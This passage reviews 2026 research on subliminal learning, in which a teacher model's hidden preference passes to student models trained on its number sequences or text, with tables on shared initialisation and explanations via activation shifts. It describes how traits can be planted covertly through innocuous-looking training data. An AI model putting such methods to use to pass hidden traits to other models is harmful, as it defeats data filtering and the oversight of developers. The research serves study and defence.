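Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the starting model has to be the same. They used Pythia models with 160 million parameters, which is small for language models, and varied the initial weights and the order of the pre-training data. Control students were trained on numbers from models without the preference. The table gives the share of students that favoured the animal more than every control did, and the median gain in the animal's probability among those students.

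| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among these |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared start, but it is far weaker without one. Many of the strongest results between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

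Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model instructed to love cats. The Qwen student then named the cat as its favourite animal in 57–80% of answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in only a few per cent. The training method also mattered. On a smaller dataset, a Qwen student named the cat 3% of the time when training updated all its weights, and 87% when it updated only a very small add-on to the network.

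Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the difference between numbers and text in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They argue that the teacher's instruction acts mainly as a fixed shift in its internal activations, which the student learns to copy. Some effects of the shift follow from its meaning, and others are specific to the model. Number sequences can show only the model-specific effects, which have little influence on a different model.

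They tested this by applying such shifts to a Qwen and an OLMo model. Each model's own shift helped it predict the data it had generated under the same preference, but OLMo's shifts made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Those shifts didn't help OLMo predict Qwen's ordinary text either, so the test does more to explain why numbers failed to transfer than why text succeeded.

Feng and colleagues offer more direct evidence on text. They found subtle traces of the preference in Draganov and colleagues' data. When they filtered the data more strictly, a student expressed the preference about half as often in one setting, though they ran this only once. The traces seem to account for at least part of the effect, but the experiment did not compare students from different model families.

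An experiment by Tang and colleagues also suggests that shared meaning helps a preference cross between models. Students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from its numbers. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, with much less training. These probabilities cover animal names, which mean the same thing in both models. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely words, the researchers removed the animal names from the training loss, and almost none of the preference passed from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one.
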